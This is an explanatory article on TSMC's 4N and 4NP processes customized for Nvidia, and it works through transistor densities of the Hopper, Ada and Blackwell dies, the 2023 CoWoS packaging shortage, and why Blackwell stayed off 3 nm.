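# TSMC 4N and 4NP, Nvidia's custom chip processes, and the move to 3 nanometres

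## TSMC's 5-nanometre family and what a custom process is

4N and 4NP are manufacturing processes that the Taiwanese company TSMC runs for Nvidia. Nvidia, an American company, designs the graphics processors (GPUs) behind much of today's AI but owns no chip factories. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. It has made Nvidia's Hopper and Ada chips on 4N since 2022, and it makes the later Blackwell data-centre chips on 4NP. Both processes are custom versions within TSMC's "5-nanometre" family, whose standard versions are available to all its customers. Neither company has published much about the custom versions, so any explanation of them has to start with the standard ones.

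A process is the whole recipe for turning a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into working circuits. For each layer of the chip, a lithography machine projects the pattern of a mask, a patterned plate, onto the wafer, and etching and deposition turn that pattern into physical structures. The transistors are at the bottom, and the metal stack above them contains more than a dozen layers of wiring. WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* lists around 81 masks for TSMC's N5. The number would have been nearer 115 without extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can print in one exposure a pattern that older machines need several exposures to print. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work.

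### Why nothing in a 5 nm chip measures 5 nm

A process node is one generation of this technology. Until the mid-1990s, a node's name gave the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current. This was also about half the spacing between the finest wires. Each generation shrank both dimensions by about 30%, so about twice as many transistors fitted in the same area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). After the mid-1990s, the two dimensions no longer shrank at the same rate, and the name stopped matching the gate length. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* gives the examples of the 130 nm node, whose gates were only 70 nm long, and Intel's 22 nm node of 2011, whose gates were 26 nm long.

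The names still kept shrinking on schedule. EDACafe (2020), citing that year's edition of the industry's technology roadmap, reports that marketing pressure in the 1990s pushed chipmakers towards more aggressive names, and each new name became 70% of the previous one. Seventy percent of 7 is 4.9, which was rounded to "5 nm". The label "4 nm" is not part of that sequence, because TSMC uses it for refinements of its 5 nm process.

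Two real dimensions are far more informative about a process: the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the minimum metal pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest layer. TSMC gave neither when it presented N5 in 2019. Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* reports a gate pitch of 51 nm, measured from electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 phone chip. It gives the minimum metal pitch as 28 nm, which agrees with TSMC's disclosure that N5's tightest wiring is 30% finer than the 40 nm of the preceding node, N7. Chen, in *2nd A15 teardown (TSMC N5) from Angstronomics*, notes that an earlier teardown had found nothing much below 40 nm, and infers that pitches from 28 to 40 nm coexist on a layer.

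From such dimensions one can calculate a nominal transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). The usual formula, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted in 2017, assumes silicon filled with just two kinds of logic block: a small NAND gate of 4 transistors, with a weight of 60%, and a larger circuit of 32 transistors, the scan flip-flop, with a weight of 40%. On N5 both are 210 nm tall. The first is three gate pitches wide and the second 19, so the density is

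0.6 × 4 / (3 × 51 × 210 nm²) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × 51 × 210 nm²) ≈ 137.6 MTr/mm².

WikiChip's figure for N5's nominal density is 138.2 MTr/mm². Much higher figures still circulate because writers misunderstood TSMC's statement that N5 packs logic about 1.8 times as densely as N7. They multiplied this ratio by N7's nominal density to get 171, or 177 in AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*. But TSMC had derived the ratio from trial layouts of an Arm processor core, not from Bohr's formula. Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 MTr/mm², which fits a nominal density of 138 much better than one of 171.

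### From N5 to N4X

TSMC has refined N5 several times since 2020. The main versions, with the gains that TSMC states for them, are these:

| Process | Volume production | Speed against N5 | Other stated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | – | about 1.8 times the logic density of N7 |
| N4 | 2022 | higher, no figure | about 6% smaller dies, more EUV layers, fewer masks |
| N4P | 2023 | +11% | 22% better power efficiency and 6% more density than N5, fewer masks |
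| N4X | 2024 | up to +15% at 1.2 volts | somewhat more leakage, no density figure |

There is also N5P, a slightly faster N5, and N4C, a cheaper late variant.

The first refinement, N4, mainly reduced area and cost. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Extends Its 5nm Family With A New Enhanced-Performance N4P Node*, its 6% shrink from N5 comes from better cell layouts and changes to the design rules, which set the minimum widths and spacings in a chip's layout. TSMC (2021) announced N4P as 11% faster than N5 and 6% faster than N4, which implies that N4 is about 5% faster than N5. N4P is no denser than N4, since both are 6% denser than N5.

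N4X is for chips that run hot and fast. TSMC (2021) promised up to 4% more speed than N4P at 1.2 volts when it launched N4X, and now puts the gain at 6%. Shilov (2021) noted in *TSMC Unveils N4X Node* that the company had not disclosed how the changes in N4X affected density.

All of these are the foundry's own advertised figures for typical circuits, and a customer cannot get every gain at once. For example, TSMC claimed that N5 offered 15% more speed than N7 at the same power or 30% less power at the same speed, and a designer picks a point in between.

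### What a foundry can change for one customer

Angstronomics observes that process variants do not normally change a node's critical dimensions, apart from an occasional small loosening of the gate pitch. That is a reasonable way to distinguish a variant from a new node. N3E, from the 3-nanometre family that followed, has about 1.6 times the logic density of N5 by TSMC's account, whereas N4 and N4P gained 6%. A foundry can still adjust many other things in a variant, and N4X is the best public example because TSMC has described it in some detail.

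Each type of transistor has a threshold voltage at which it switches on. A low threshold makes a transistor fast, but it also lets more current leak when the transistor is off, so a foundry offers several types and designers reserve the leaky ones for places where timing is tight. Shilov (2023) reports in *TSMC Details N4X Process for HPC* that TSMC added four types to N4P's selection to make N4X. At raised voltage, one of them is 6% faster than its N4P counterpart. Another uses 21% less power than that same N4P transistor at equal speed.

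Designers usually assemble logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks such as the NAND gate above, rather than placing transistors one by one. A foundry can supply different sets of these cells. In N5's dense cells, each transistor has two fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current. A three-fin cell delivers more current, but Angstronomics estimates that it is 280 nm tall and needs a 57 nm gate pitch. With those dimensions, the density formula gives 92.3 MTr/mm², compared with 137.6 for the dense cells. According to WikiChip, high-performance cells give about 10% more speed in exchange for this lower density.

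Memory cells also come in different versions. SRAM, the fast memory that makes up a chip's caches, stores each bit in six transistors, and N5 has a dense cell of 0.021 µm² and a faster one of 0.025 µm². According to TSMC's *The Future is Now*, N4X lowers the resistance and stray capacitance of selected metal wiring layers, which matters more on large dies with high clock speeds. N4X also has denser capacitors, which hold charge close to the transistors and steady the supply voltage when the load jumps. TSMC says they improve performance by 2 to 3%, depending on the product. A foundry can also revise the design rules, as TSMC did for N4.

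N4X, however, keeps the SRAM and standard input/output blocks of N4P, so customers can move a design from N4P to N4X without starting again. A process can therefore change considerably and still be part of the same node.

These possibilities may not apply to 4N. Nvidia has said that its engineers worked with TSMC to optimize 4N for GPUs, but it did not name any particular change to the process.

### The density of a process and the density of a chip

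The nominal density of 138 MTr/mm² is for a hypothetical area containing only logic. A finished chip's density is its transistor count divided by its die area, and it depends heavily on what the designers put on the die.

SRAM is regular and packs tightly. Six transistors in 0.021 µm² give a density of 286 MTr/mm², the figure Moore reports for a TSMC test array. The support circuits around the cells also take up space, and WikiChip's allowance for them brings a real cache closer to 200 MTr/mm². Analogue and input/output circuits need large transistors, so they add few to the count. In SemiWiki's breakdown of ten chips of the 7 and 5 nm class, including an Nvidia GPU, logic took up slightly less than half of the die area, memory took up slightly less than a third, and input/output, analogue and other circuits took up the rest.

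By a rough calculation, the choice of logic cells and SRAM can lower a chip's transistor density by a quarter on the same process. The calculation assumes a die with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, the mix TSMC uses in its own comparisons, and counts no transistors in the analogue part. Such a chip has about 129 MTr/mm² with dense cells and dense SRAM, and about 97 with three-fin cells and the faster SRAM.

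So a chip's density cannot identify its process, and a rise in density from one GPU to the next does not necessarily mean that the process improved. Extra cache alone can raise density, as WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* warns. For that reason, Bohr wanted manufacturers to publish the SRAM cell size next to the logic density.

### The reticle limit and CoWoS

Density matters to Nvidia partly because die size is limited. A lithography machine exposes the wafer one field at a time, and the largest field measures 26 by 33 mm, about 858 mm². This is the reticle limit (a reticle is a mask). Nvidia has worked close to it for years. Volta, its 2017 data-centre GPU, had a die of 815 mm², which Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* described as almost a full reticle, with a high risk of defects.

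A small, early N5 test chip yielded 80% on average in 2019. If defects fall at random, a die five times as large has a yield of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Yields improve as a process matures, and a GPU maker can sell a flawed die with some of its cores switched off, but a large die is always more likely to have a defect than a small one made on the same process.

Packaging offers a way past the limit. CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) is TSMC's method of setting dies side by side on a common base with very fine wiring, so that they can exchange data almost as if they were one chip. A GPU package usually has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and Volta already had four, mounted with the processor on a silicon carrier. The package can also hold more than one GPU die. CoWoS is a separate production step from making the dies and has its own capacity, so a shortage of either dies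 or packaging capacity can delay the finished product.

### Nvidia's earlier custom processes, and four confusing names

Nvidia had custom processes well before 4N. TSMC made Volta on a process called 12 nm FFN. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* explained that this was a customized, higher-performance version of TSMC's 12 nm process and that the N stood for Nvidia. Nvidia's specifications for the Ada generation also list the processes for the two previous generations of gaming cards, "TSMC 12 nm FFN (FinFET NVIDIA)" for Turing (2018) and Samsung's 8N for consumer Ampere (2020). Nvidia describes both 8N and 4N as an "NVIDIA Custom Process".

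Custom process names are therefore not unique to TSMC or to AI chips. They also do not determine transistor density. Volta has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 mm², or 25.9 million per mm², while Turing, on a process with the same name, has 18.6 billion on 754 mm², or 24.7 million per mm². Consumer Ampere, made by Samsung, has 28.3 billion on 628.4 mm², or 45.0 million per mm².

The names of TSMC's standard processes begin with the letter, while those of Nvidia's custom processes begin with the number. N4 and N4P are available to any customer, and the gains in the table above apply to them. 4N is the custom process for Hopper and Ada, and 4NP is its successor for data-centre Blackwell. The similar names are not evidence that 4N is N4 or that 4NP is N4P, so TSMC's figures of 11%, 22% and 6% cannot be assumed to apply to Blackwell. The standard process from which each custom one started cannot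 be inferred from the names either. WikiChip groups 4N with N5 and N5P, apart from N4 and N4P, and gives no density for it.

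## 4N in Hopper and Ada, 2022 to 2023

Nvidia introduced two generations of GPU on 4N in 2022, Hopper and Ada. Hopper is for data centres, and its main product is the H100. Ada is mainly for gaming and graphics, although Nvidia also sells Ada cards for data centres. Ada's largest die, AD102, is used in the GeForce RTX 4090.

### What Nvidia has said about 4N

Nvidia has publicly described the customization in only a few phrases. It calls the process "TSMC's 4N process customized for NVIDIA" in its Hopper white paper and "custom tailored for NVIDIA's accelerated compute needs" in the H100 datasheet of September 2022. Nvidia is slightly more specific in the Ada white paper, where it writes that its engineers worked closely with TSMC "to optimize the process for GPU production". It also credits "manufacturing innovations and materials research" for a GPU with 76.3 billion transistors that can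 run above 2.5 GHz on 450 watts, but doesn't say what the innovations were.

So TSMC changed something for Nvidia, and Nvidia took part in the work. Nvidia does not give a gate pitch, cell height, SRAM cell size, list of transistor types or yield for 4N, and does not compare it with N5 or N4.

Nvidia (2022) compares 4N with N7, the process used for Hopper's predecessor. It says 4N allowed the H100 to run at higher frequencies, do more work per watt and hold more streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated blocks that contain a GPU's arithmetic units. But any process in the N5 family would have brought gains of this kind over N7, so the comparison doesn't show what the customization contributed.

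According to the Ada white paper, Nvidia used high-speed transistors in the chip's critical paths, the signal routes whose delay limits the clock speed of the rest of the chip, and the RTX 4090 reached a boost clock of 2.52 GHz. Using these transistors was a design decision, not a feature of 4N, and chip designers make such decisions on both standard and custom processes. Nvidia describes this as optimizing "the design of the GPU", separately from its work with TSMC on the process.

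### N5 or N4?

Most of the published evidence on 4N's parent process favours N5, but none of it is strong.

The trade press disagrees on whether 4N is a 5 nm or a 4 nm process. HWCooling's *Blackwell* describes it as a version of N5 with custom modifications for Nvidia. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*, a database entry for the Hopper die, gives the process type as 4N and the process size as 5 nm. TechPowerUp's news article *NVIDIA "Blackwell" GeForce RTX to Feature Same 5nm-based TSMC 4N Foundry Node* (2024) reports that TSMC regards 4N as a derivative of its 5 nm process, but cites no source. Gwennap's *Nvidia Ada Doubles GPU Performance*, however, describes Ada as a shrink "from 8nm to 4nm". All of these writers may just be repeating labels.

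*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, covers ten years of GPU progress, ending with the H100. Its slides list the processes of that decade as 28, 16, 7 and 5 nm. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the Blackwell B200 to the chart and "4nm" to the list. These two slides suggest that Dally counts 4N as 5 nm and 4NP as 4 nm, though he may have been using round labels.

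Even if the inference is right, "5 nm" can mean the whole family. On its Q2 2023 earnings call, TSMC said 5 nm made up 30% of its wafer revenue, 7 nm made up 23%, and all processes at 7 nm and below made up 53%. The first two figures add up to the third, which leaves no separate share for N4, although N4 had been in volume production since 2022. TSMC evidently counts N4 as 5 nm, so the label is compatible with either parent process.

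The analysis firm TechInsights has cut open the 4N chip in an RTX 4090 and photographed its transistors and wiring with electron microscopes. The firm's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 GPU TSMC 4N FinFET Custom Process* covers the critical dimensions, the materials, and cross-sections of the fins, gates and lower metal layers, according to its product page. The findings are behind a paywall, and the public page gives no measurements. The same is true of the firm's floorplan analysis of the H100, *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Tensor Core GPU TSMC Custom NVIDIA 4N FinFET Process*.

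N4's 6% shrink came from cell layouts and design rules, so N4 and N5 probably have the same gate pitch, and the pitch alone might not distinguish them. Measuring the cells would be more useful and could also show whether Nvidia's version differs from both.

4N belongs to the N5 family, but the exact process it derives from is unconfirmed. This matters little in practice, since N4 is only a small step from N5.

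### Why two 4N chips differ by 28% in density

The transistor counts and die areas that Nvidia has published give these densities:

| Die | Product | Process | Transistors | Area | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA100 | A100 | TSMC N7 | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 65.6 |
| GH100 | H100 | TSMC 4N | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98.3 |
| GA102 | RTX 3090 Ti | Samsung 8N | 28.3 billion | 628.4 mm² | 45.0 |
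| AD102 | RTX 4090 | TSMC 4N | 76.3 billion | 608.5 mm² | 125.4 |

AD102 has almost as many transistors as GH100 in three quarters of the area, which makes it 28% denser. It reaches 91% of N5's nominal density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre, while GH100 reaches 71%. Nvidia has not explained the difference. Possible causes are cache, interfaces and the choice of cells, and each can be roughly tested using the published specifications.

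Cache explains almost none of the density gap between AD102 and GH100, even though SRAM packs tightly and AD102 has more of it. AD102's level 2 cache, which all the SMs share, holds 96 MB, 16 times as much as GA102's, while GH100's holds 60 MB. But GH100 has twice as much level 1 cache in each SM (256 KB against 128 KB). Both dies have 144 SMs, with 256 KB of registers in each. These memories total about 150 MB on AD102 and 132 MB on GH100. At six transistors per bit, the extra 18 MB is about 0.9 billion transistors. To match AD102's density, GH100 would need 102 billion transistors on its 814 mm², 22 billion more than it has. Excluding these memories from both chips, and assuming a density of 200 MTr/mm² for them, AD102 is still 28% denser, at about 120 MTr/mm² against 94.

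Interfaces are a better candidate, since they add area but few transistors, and GH100 has more of them. It has connections for six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with 6,144 data lines in total, whereas AD102 has a 384-bit interface to ordinary graphics memory. GH100 also has 18 ports for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. HBM is only millimetres away, so each line needs a much smaller driver, and sixteen times as many memory lines take less than sixteen times the area, but the total could still be large.

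At AD102's density, GH100's 80 billion transistors would fit on 638 mm². For interfaces alone to explain the difference, the other 176 mm², or 22% of the die, would have to be nearly empty of transistors, in addition to the share of such area that AD102 already has. That seems a lot. Nvidia's earlier chips also cast doubt on this explanation. Volta, which used HBM, was slightly denser than Turing, which used graphics memory and was made on a process with the same name.

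The choice of cells could in principle explain the whole gap. In the rough calculation for a generic N5 chip, changing the cells and SRAM lowered the density from 129 to 97 MTr/mm², close to the densities of AD102 and GH100. But designers usually accept larger cells to gain speed, and here the denser chip, AD102, has the higher clock. TechPowerUp lists a top boost clock of 2.52 GHz for the RTX 4090 and 1.98 GHz for the H100. Nvidia might have used larger cells in GH100 for another reason, such as holding its clock at a lower voltage under constant heavy load. That is speculation, as Nvidia has published nothing about the cells in either chip.

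GA100 reaches 69% of N7's nominal density of about 95 MTr/mm², and GH100 reaches nearly the same fraction of N5's. The lower density may well come from how Nvidia has designed its recent data-centre GPUs rather than from 4N. The most likely explanation is a mixture of interfaces and physical design choices, in unknown proportions. A floorplan with measured areas, like the one TechInsights sells, should at least show how much of GH100 its interfaces take up.

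### How much of the gain came from the process

Transistor density rose by 50% from GA100 to GH100 and 2.8-fold from GA102 to AD102. The data-centre line moved to 4N from TSMC's N7, while the gaming line moved from Samsung's 8N, an older and much less dense process. The larger increase in the gaming line is therefore not evidence that Ada made better use of 4N.

For the H100, Nvidia has published its own breakdown of the gain in peak AI throughput over the A100:

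- 1.22 times from having 132 active SMs instead of 108
- 2 times from a new generation of Tensor Cores, the units in each SM that multiply matrices
- 2 times from FP8, a number format with 8 bits instead of 16
- about 1.3 times from higher clock frequencies

Multiplied together, these factors give about 6.3, which Nvidia rounds to 6. A finer process most directly helps increase the number of SMs and the clock speed, which together contribute a factor of only 1.6. Not all of that is due to 4N, because the H100's power limit is 700 watts, compared with 400 for the A100, and the extra power lets it run faster. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the H100 has 3.2 times the throughput for 1.75 times the power in Nvidia's preliminary figures, or about 1.8 times the work per watt.

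The rest of GH100's improvement depended on the process as well as the architecture. At GA100's density, GH100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 1,220 mm², far beyond the reticle limit of 858 mm². GA100 was already close to that limit, so Nvidia could not have built GH100 as a single die without a denser process. The doubled Tensor Cores are an architectural change, but they needed the space that the denser process provided, so the chip's gains cannot be divided cleanly between the two.

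In the 2023 talk, Dally broke down a thousandfold increase in single-chip AI performance over ten years: about 16 times from simpler number formats, 12.5 times from more complex instructions, 2.5 times from the process, and 2 times from sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros in a model's weights. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the talk, describes the process gain as "only" 2.5 times. That gain covers three moves, from 28 nm to 16, 7 and then 5. If each had contributed equally, each would have been worth about 1.36 times, but this is an illustration, not an estimate for 4N. The slides do not explain how Dally separated the effect of the process from the gains that the extra transistors made possible.

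Ada is in some ways a cleaner case because, according to Gwennap, it uses the same basic core design as Ampere. The RTX 4090 has 1.52 times as many cores as the RTX 3090 Ti and a boost clock 1.35 times as high. Together, these fully account for the 2.07-fold increase in peak throughput for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, from 40 to 82.6 trillion operations per second. Both cards have a power limit of 450 watts. Nvidia states the same doubling between its A40 and L40 data-centre cards, at 300 watts each.

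Much of a doubling at constant power, with nearly the same cores, must come from the new process. But the doubling reflects the full move from Samsung's 8N to TSMC's 4N, plus Nvidia's work on the critical paths. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the customization. That would require building the same design on both 4N and standard N5, and Nvidia has published no such comparison.

### The H100 shortage of 2023

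Demand for the H100 rose sharply in 2023 as companies rushed to build generative AI, and Nvidia's customers could not buy as many as they wanted. Making each H100 requires a 4N die, five stacks of HBM, and CoWoS packaging capacity to join them.

TSMC's leaders consistently said packaging was the bottleneck. When an analyst asked about the queue for AI accelerators on TSMC's July 2023 call, chief executive C. C. Wei answered that for "the front-end part", meaning making the dies, "we don't have any problem to support". But CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight. Wei expected relief towards the end of 2024, and TSMC planned to double CoWoS capacity that year.

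In September the chairman, Mark Liu, told the newspaper Nikkei that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not of AI chips, as Shilov (2023) reported. TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and Liu expected the problem to ease in a year and a half, slightly later than Wei had forecast. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) adds that Liu blamed a sudden threefold increase in demand for CoWoS.

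Wei and Liu were speaking about AI chips in general, and neither mentioned 4N, but their statements are credible for the H100 because the chip industry was in a slump in 2023. TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year, and it blamed lower use of its factories for a drop in profit margins. Processors for AI servers brought in only about 6% of its revenue, and Wei agreed with an analyst that almost every other kind of product would be weak in the second half of the year. TSMC was therefore unlikely to have been short of 5 nm wafers, although it did not give utilization figures for each process.

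The shortage also affected chips made on different processes. According to Shilov, Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's competing accelerators and several cloud companies' own chips needed TSMC's packaging. The A100's die is made on N7 and the H100's on 4N, so they compete for CoWoS capacity but not for wafers from the same process.

Other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, offered similar technology but were slow to expand. Analysts cited by Shilov said the work needs heavy investment and carries more risk than ordinary packaging. A mistake with an advanced package can ruin several dies and all the memory stacks beside them, rather than the single chip lost with an ordinary processor. TSMC was cautious too. On the July call, Liu said the company could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue into the next year.

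Memory supply is harder to judge because other companies make HBM, and TSMC's assurances cover only its own factories. The evidence from TSMC suggests that CoWoS was the main limit on its side of the supply chain and that a shortage of 4N wafers was unlikely, but it does not rule out HBM as a second constraint on the H100.

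## 4NP in Blackwell, 2024 to 2025

Nvidia announced Hopper's successor, Blackwell, in March 2024. The data-centre version is a package of two large dies that software treats as a single GPU, and TSMC makes both dies on 4NP. Nvidia sells it on its own as the B200 and as part of the GB200, a module with two of these GPUs and one Nvidia Grace central processor.

### What Nvidia has said about 4NP

Nvidia has said even less about 4NP than about 4N. On its Blackwell page, Nvidia calls 4NP "custom-built" and lists 208 billion transistors across two "reticle-limited" dies, or 104 billion per die. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, by Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024), gives the combined area of the two dies as more than 1,600 mm². Neither source explains how 4NP differs from 4N.

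*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) collects specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs going back to 2006. Nvidia's public documentation for Blackwell was less exhaustive than for earlier generations, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some of the values.

According to Tirumala and Wong, Nvidia uses 4NP not only for GPUs but also for the NVLink Switch, a chip of more than 800 mm² that connects up to 72 GPUs in a rack. The customized process therefore also suits a chip that mostly moves data.

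### Is 4NP a version of N4P?

Analyst Joseph Byrne made the most specific public guess in XPU.pub's *Nvidia Blackwell GPU Promises 30× Speedup, but Expect 3×*, writing that 4NP is likely Nvidia's version of N4P and likely adds metal layers to the standard recipe. Extra layers would make sense because they give more room for wiring and for bringing current to the chip's 104 billion transistors, though they require more masks. Byrne cites no evidence for them, however, and they would not show up in a transistor count.

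Other writers describe 4NP as a version of 4N. Smith (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, calls it a higher-performing version, and HWCooling describes it as 4N with some further tuning. The Next Platform (2024) calls the process N4P but also describes it as a refinement of the custom process used for Hopper. The two accounts are compatible if 4N came from N5 and Nvidia then adopted the changes that TSMC had made for N4P. Some writers don't distinguish 4NP from N4P. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), an academic paper, lists the B200's process as N4P in a table.

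TechInsights has since cut open a B200 die. The public summary of its *TSMC 4NP Process Technology (NVIDIA variant) Process Analysis* (2025) confirms that 4NP is a custom Nvidia process with fin-shaped transistors. According to the summary, the full analysis covers the transistors, contacts and metal layers, with electron-microscope images of each. A cross-section would show the number of metal layers and so test half of Byrne's guess, but the summary gives no layer count or dimensions. The N4P inference remains plausible but unconfirmed.

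### Did 4NP raise density by 30%?

The day after the launch, Ganti (2024) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 series Blackwell GPUs to be manufactured* that Kopite7kimi, a well-known leaker of Nvidia's plans, had said 4NP would increase transistor density by 30%. Ganti pointed out that this was far more than the 6% associated with N4P. Kopite7kimi added that Nvidia would also use 4NP for GB202, the largest of the coming gaming dies.

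The 30% figure holds as a comparison between two chips. A Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, and GH100, the Hopper die, has 80 billion on about the same area. Nvidia has not given the exact area of a Blackwell die, but it says two together cover more than 1,600 mm², and they cannot exceed twice the reticle limit, or 1,716 mm². The density is therefore between about 121 and 130 MTr/mm², 23 to 32% more than GH100's.

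TechInsights (2025) describes the die area as a "near doubling" of Hopper's. Taken literally, that would mean an area of less than 1,628 mm² and a density of at least 128 million transistors per mm², but the phrase is probably too loose to rely on.

The claim that 4NP packs transistors 30% more tightly than 4N is wrong as a description of the process. AD102, the largest Ada die, had already reached 125 MTr/mm² on 4N. A 30% gain would bring a chip designed like AD102 to about 163 MTr/mm² on 4NP, and the Blackwell die is far below that.

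HWCooling reports that Nvidia kept GB202 on 4N, along with the rest of the gaming line, contrary to what the leaker expected. GB202 has 92.2 billion transistors on 750 mm², or 123 MTr/mm², slightly less than AD102. The next die down, GB203, has almost the same size, transistor count and density as its Ada predecessor. Except for GH100, at 98 MTr/mm², Nvidia's large dies from 2022 to 2025 all have densities of about 120 to 130 MTr/mm², whether on 4N or 4NP.

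Most of the increase over GH100 therefore probably came from the design. If 4NP did bring N4P's 6%, that would account for about a fifth of the increase. Some of the rest may come from each Blackwell die having fewer interfaces. Each die connects to four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while GH100 has connections for six. The GPU still has 18 NVLink ports, but each die needs only nine if Nvidia split them evenly. However, the 10-terabyte-per-second link between the dies takes up part of one edge of each. Nvidia may also have chosen denser cells.

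### Why Blackwell did not use N3

TSMC's 3-nanometre process family was already in volume production when Nvidia launched Blackwell, and Smith found it curious that Nvidia had not used it. He wrote that for the first time in ages, a new Nvidia generation did not get the benefits of a major new node.

A single N3 die could not have replaced the pair. Fitting 208 billion transistors on one die within the reticle limit would take 242 MTr/mm². N3E has about 1.6 times the logic density of N5, or roughly 220 MTr/mm² for a die containing only logic, and a GPU contains much besides logic. N3 could have made the two dies smaller and cooler, or fit more transistors on dies of the same size.

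Byrne and The Next Platform both suspect that N3 was not ready for such large dies. The Next Platform wrote that the process apparently still had "some kinks in it", and that Blackwell was probably a bit bigger and hotter as a result. The suspicion is reasonable because yield falls quickly as die size grows. If 90% of 100 mm² phone chips made on a process work, only about 42% of dies the size of GH100 would be free of defects.

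Cost per transistor may also have favoured 4NP. If half of a die is logic, and only the logic shrinks, moving to N3E makes the die about 19% smaller. Each transistor then costs more if the wafer costs over 23% more than a 4NP wafer, even with equal yields. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so this shows only how small a price increase would cancel the benefit of the smaller die.

Nvidia was also working to a schedule. Tirumala and Wong show a roadmap with a "one-year rhythm" of data-centre products, and Nvidia must have chosen a process well before 2024, at a time when N3 was even newer. Ganti adds that using an improved 4N spared Nvidia from competing with other customers for N3 capacity. All of these reasons are outsiders' inferences. The yield of very large dies seems the most convincing, but nothing public shows how Nvidia weighed it against the others.

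Nvidia could have eased the yield problem by using more, smaller dies. In Byrne's hypothetical example, an 860 mm² die yields 45% and one about half that size yields 64%. He later added that Blackwell's real yield might well be higher than 45% because of spare units. Del Sozzo and colleagues also mention better yield as a benefit of building a GPU from several dies, but Blackwell didn't get that benefit because each of its dies is as large as Hopper's. Nvidia's stated reason for the large dies is that signals within a die are faster and denser and use less energy than signals between dies, so Tirumala and Wong recommend filling the reticle before adding more dies.

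### What the second die contributed

Blackwell has about 2.5 times Hopper's peak AI throughput at the same number format. The Next Platform splits this into a 1.25-fold gain from each die and a twofold gain from using two dies.

Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, an article on the 2025 version of the chip, lists 160 SMs, or 80 per die, while the H100 has 132 active ones. Each SM does twice as much matrix arithmetic per clock cycle as Hopper's, so the whole chip does 2 × 160/132, or 2.42, times as much per cycle as the H100. To reach the stated 5 quadrillion FP8 operations per second, its clock has to be only about 4% faster than the H100's.

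Very little of the gain in speed therefore came from faster transistors. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper and 2.5 times the throughput, so by this measure the new architecture did not do more with each transistor either. Byrne also attributed the gain mainly to the larger number of transistors.

Power is where 4NP could have mattered more. These are the figures that Smith gives for FP8 without sparsity, in quadrillions of operations per second, with the power of the GPU in the GB200 estimated from that of the whole module:

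| GPU | Power limit | FP8 throughput | Throughput against H100 | Work per watt against H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.98 | – | – |
| B100 | 700 W | 3.5 | 1.77 times | 1.77 times |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 4.5 | 2.27 times | 1.59 times |
| GPU in the GB200 | 1,200 W | 5.0 | 2.53 times | 1.47 times |

The B100, a lower-power version announced alongside the B200, is the most useful comparison because it has the same power limit as the H100. Even if 4NP delivered all of N4P's advertised 22% advantage over N5 in power efficiency, a factor of 1.45 would still have to come from elsewhere. Smith credits the architecture with virtually all of the efficiency gain, but the second die probably helped too. Byrne infers from the specifications that the B100 is the same silicon as the B200, running at about three quarters of the clock speed. A chip needs less voltage at a lower clock speed, so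 two dies running slowly can do the same work with less power than one die running fast.

The larger gains Nvidia advertised have even less to do with the process. Nvidia advertised up to 30 times Hopper's throughput in running a very large language model. Byrne attributes a factor of 2.5 to the bigger chip and a factor of 2 to FP4, a new 4-bit number format. Another factor of 3 comes mostly from moving less data between chips and moving it faster, and the last factor of 2 comes from the design of the GB200 system.

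Nvidia lists Blackwell Ultra with 1.5 times the FP4 throughput of the first Blackwell, on the same 4NP process and with the same 208 billion transistors. The power limit rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts, which accounts for only part of the gain. Nvidia also seems to have made room by removing other hardware, since Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the chip has very few units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI does not.

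### The mask change of 2024

In early August 2024, the news site The Information reported a design flaw in Blackwell. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed part of the story on 28 August in a written commentary on the quarterly results. Fierce Sensors quotes her as saying that Nvidia had "executed a change to the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield", meaning the share of chips that work. Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that the change was complete and that "there were no functional changes necessary".

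How late this made Blackwell depends on which Nvidia schedule is used. Fortune (2024) judged that shipping in the fourth quarter only just met Nvidia's plan for the second half of the year. But Quartz reports that one quarter earlier, Huang had told analysts to expect the first shipments in the second quarter. According to Kress, the Blackwell units Nvidia shipped that quarter were customer samples.

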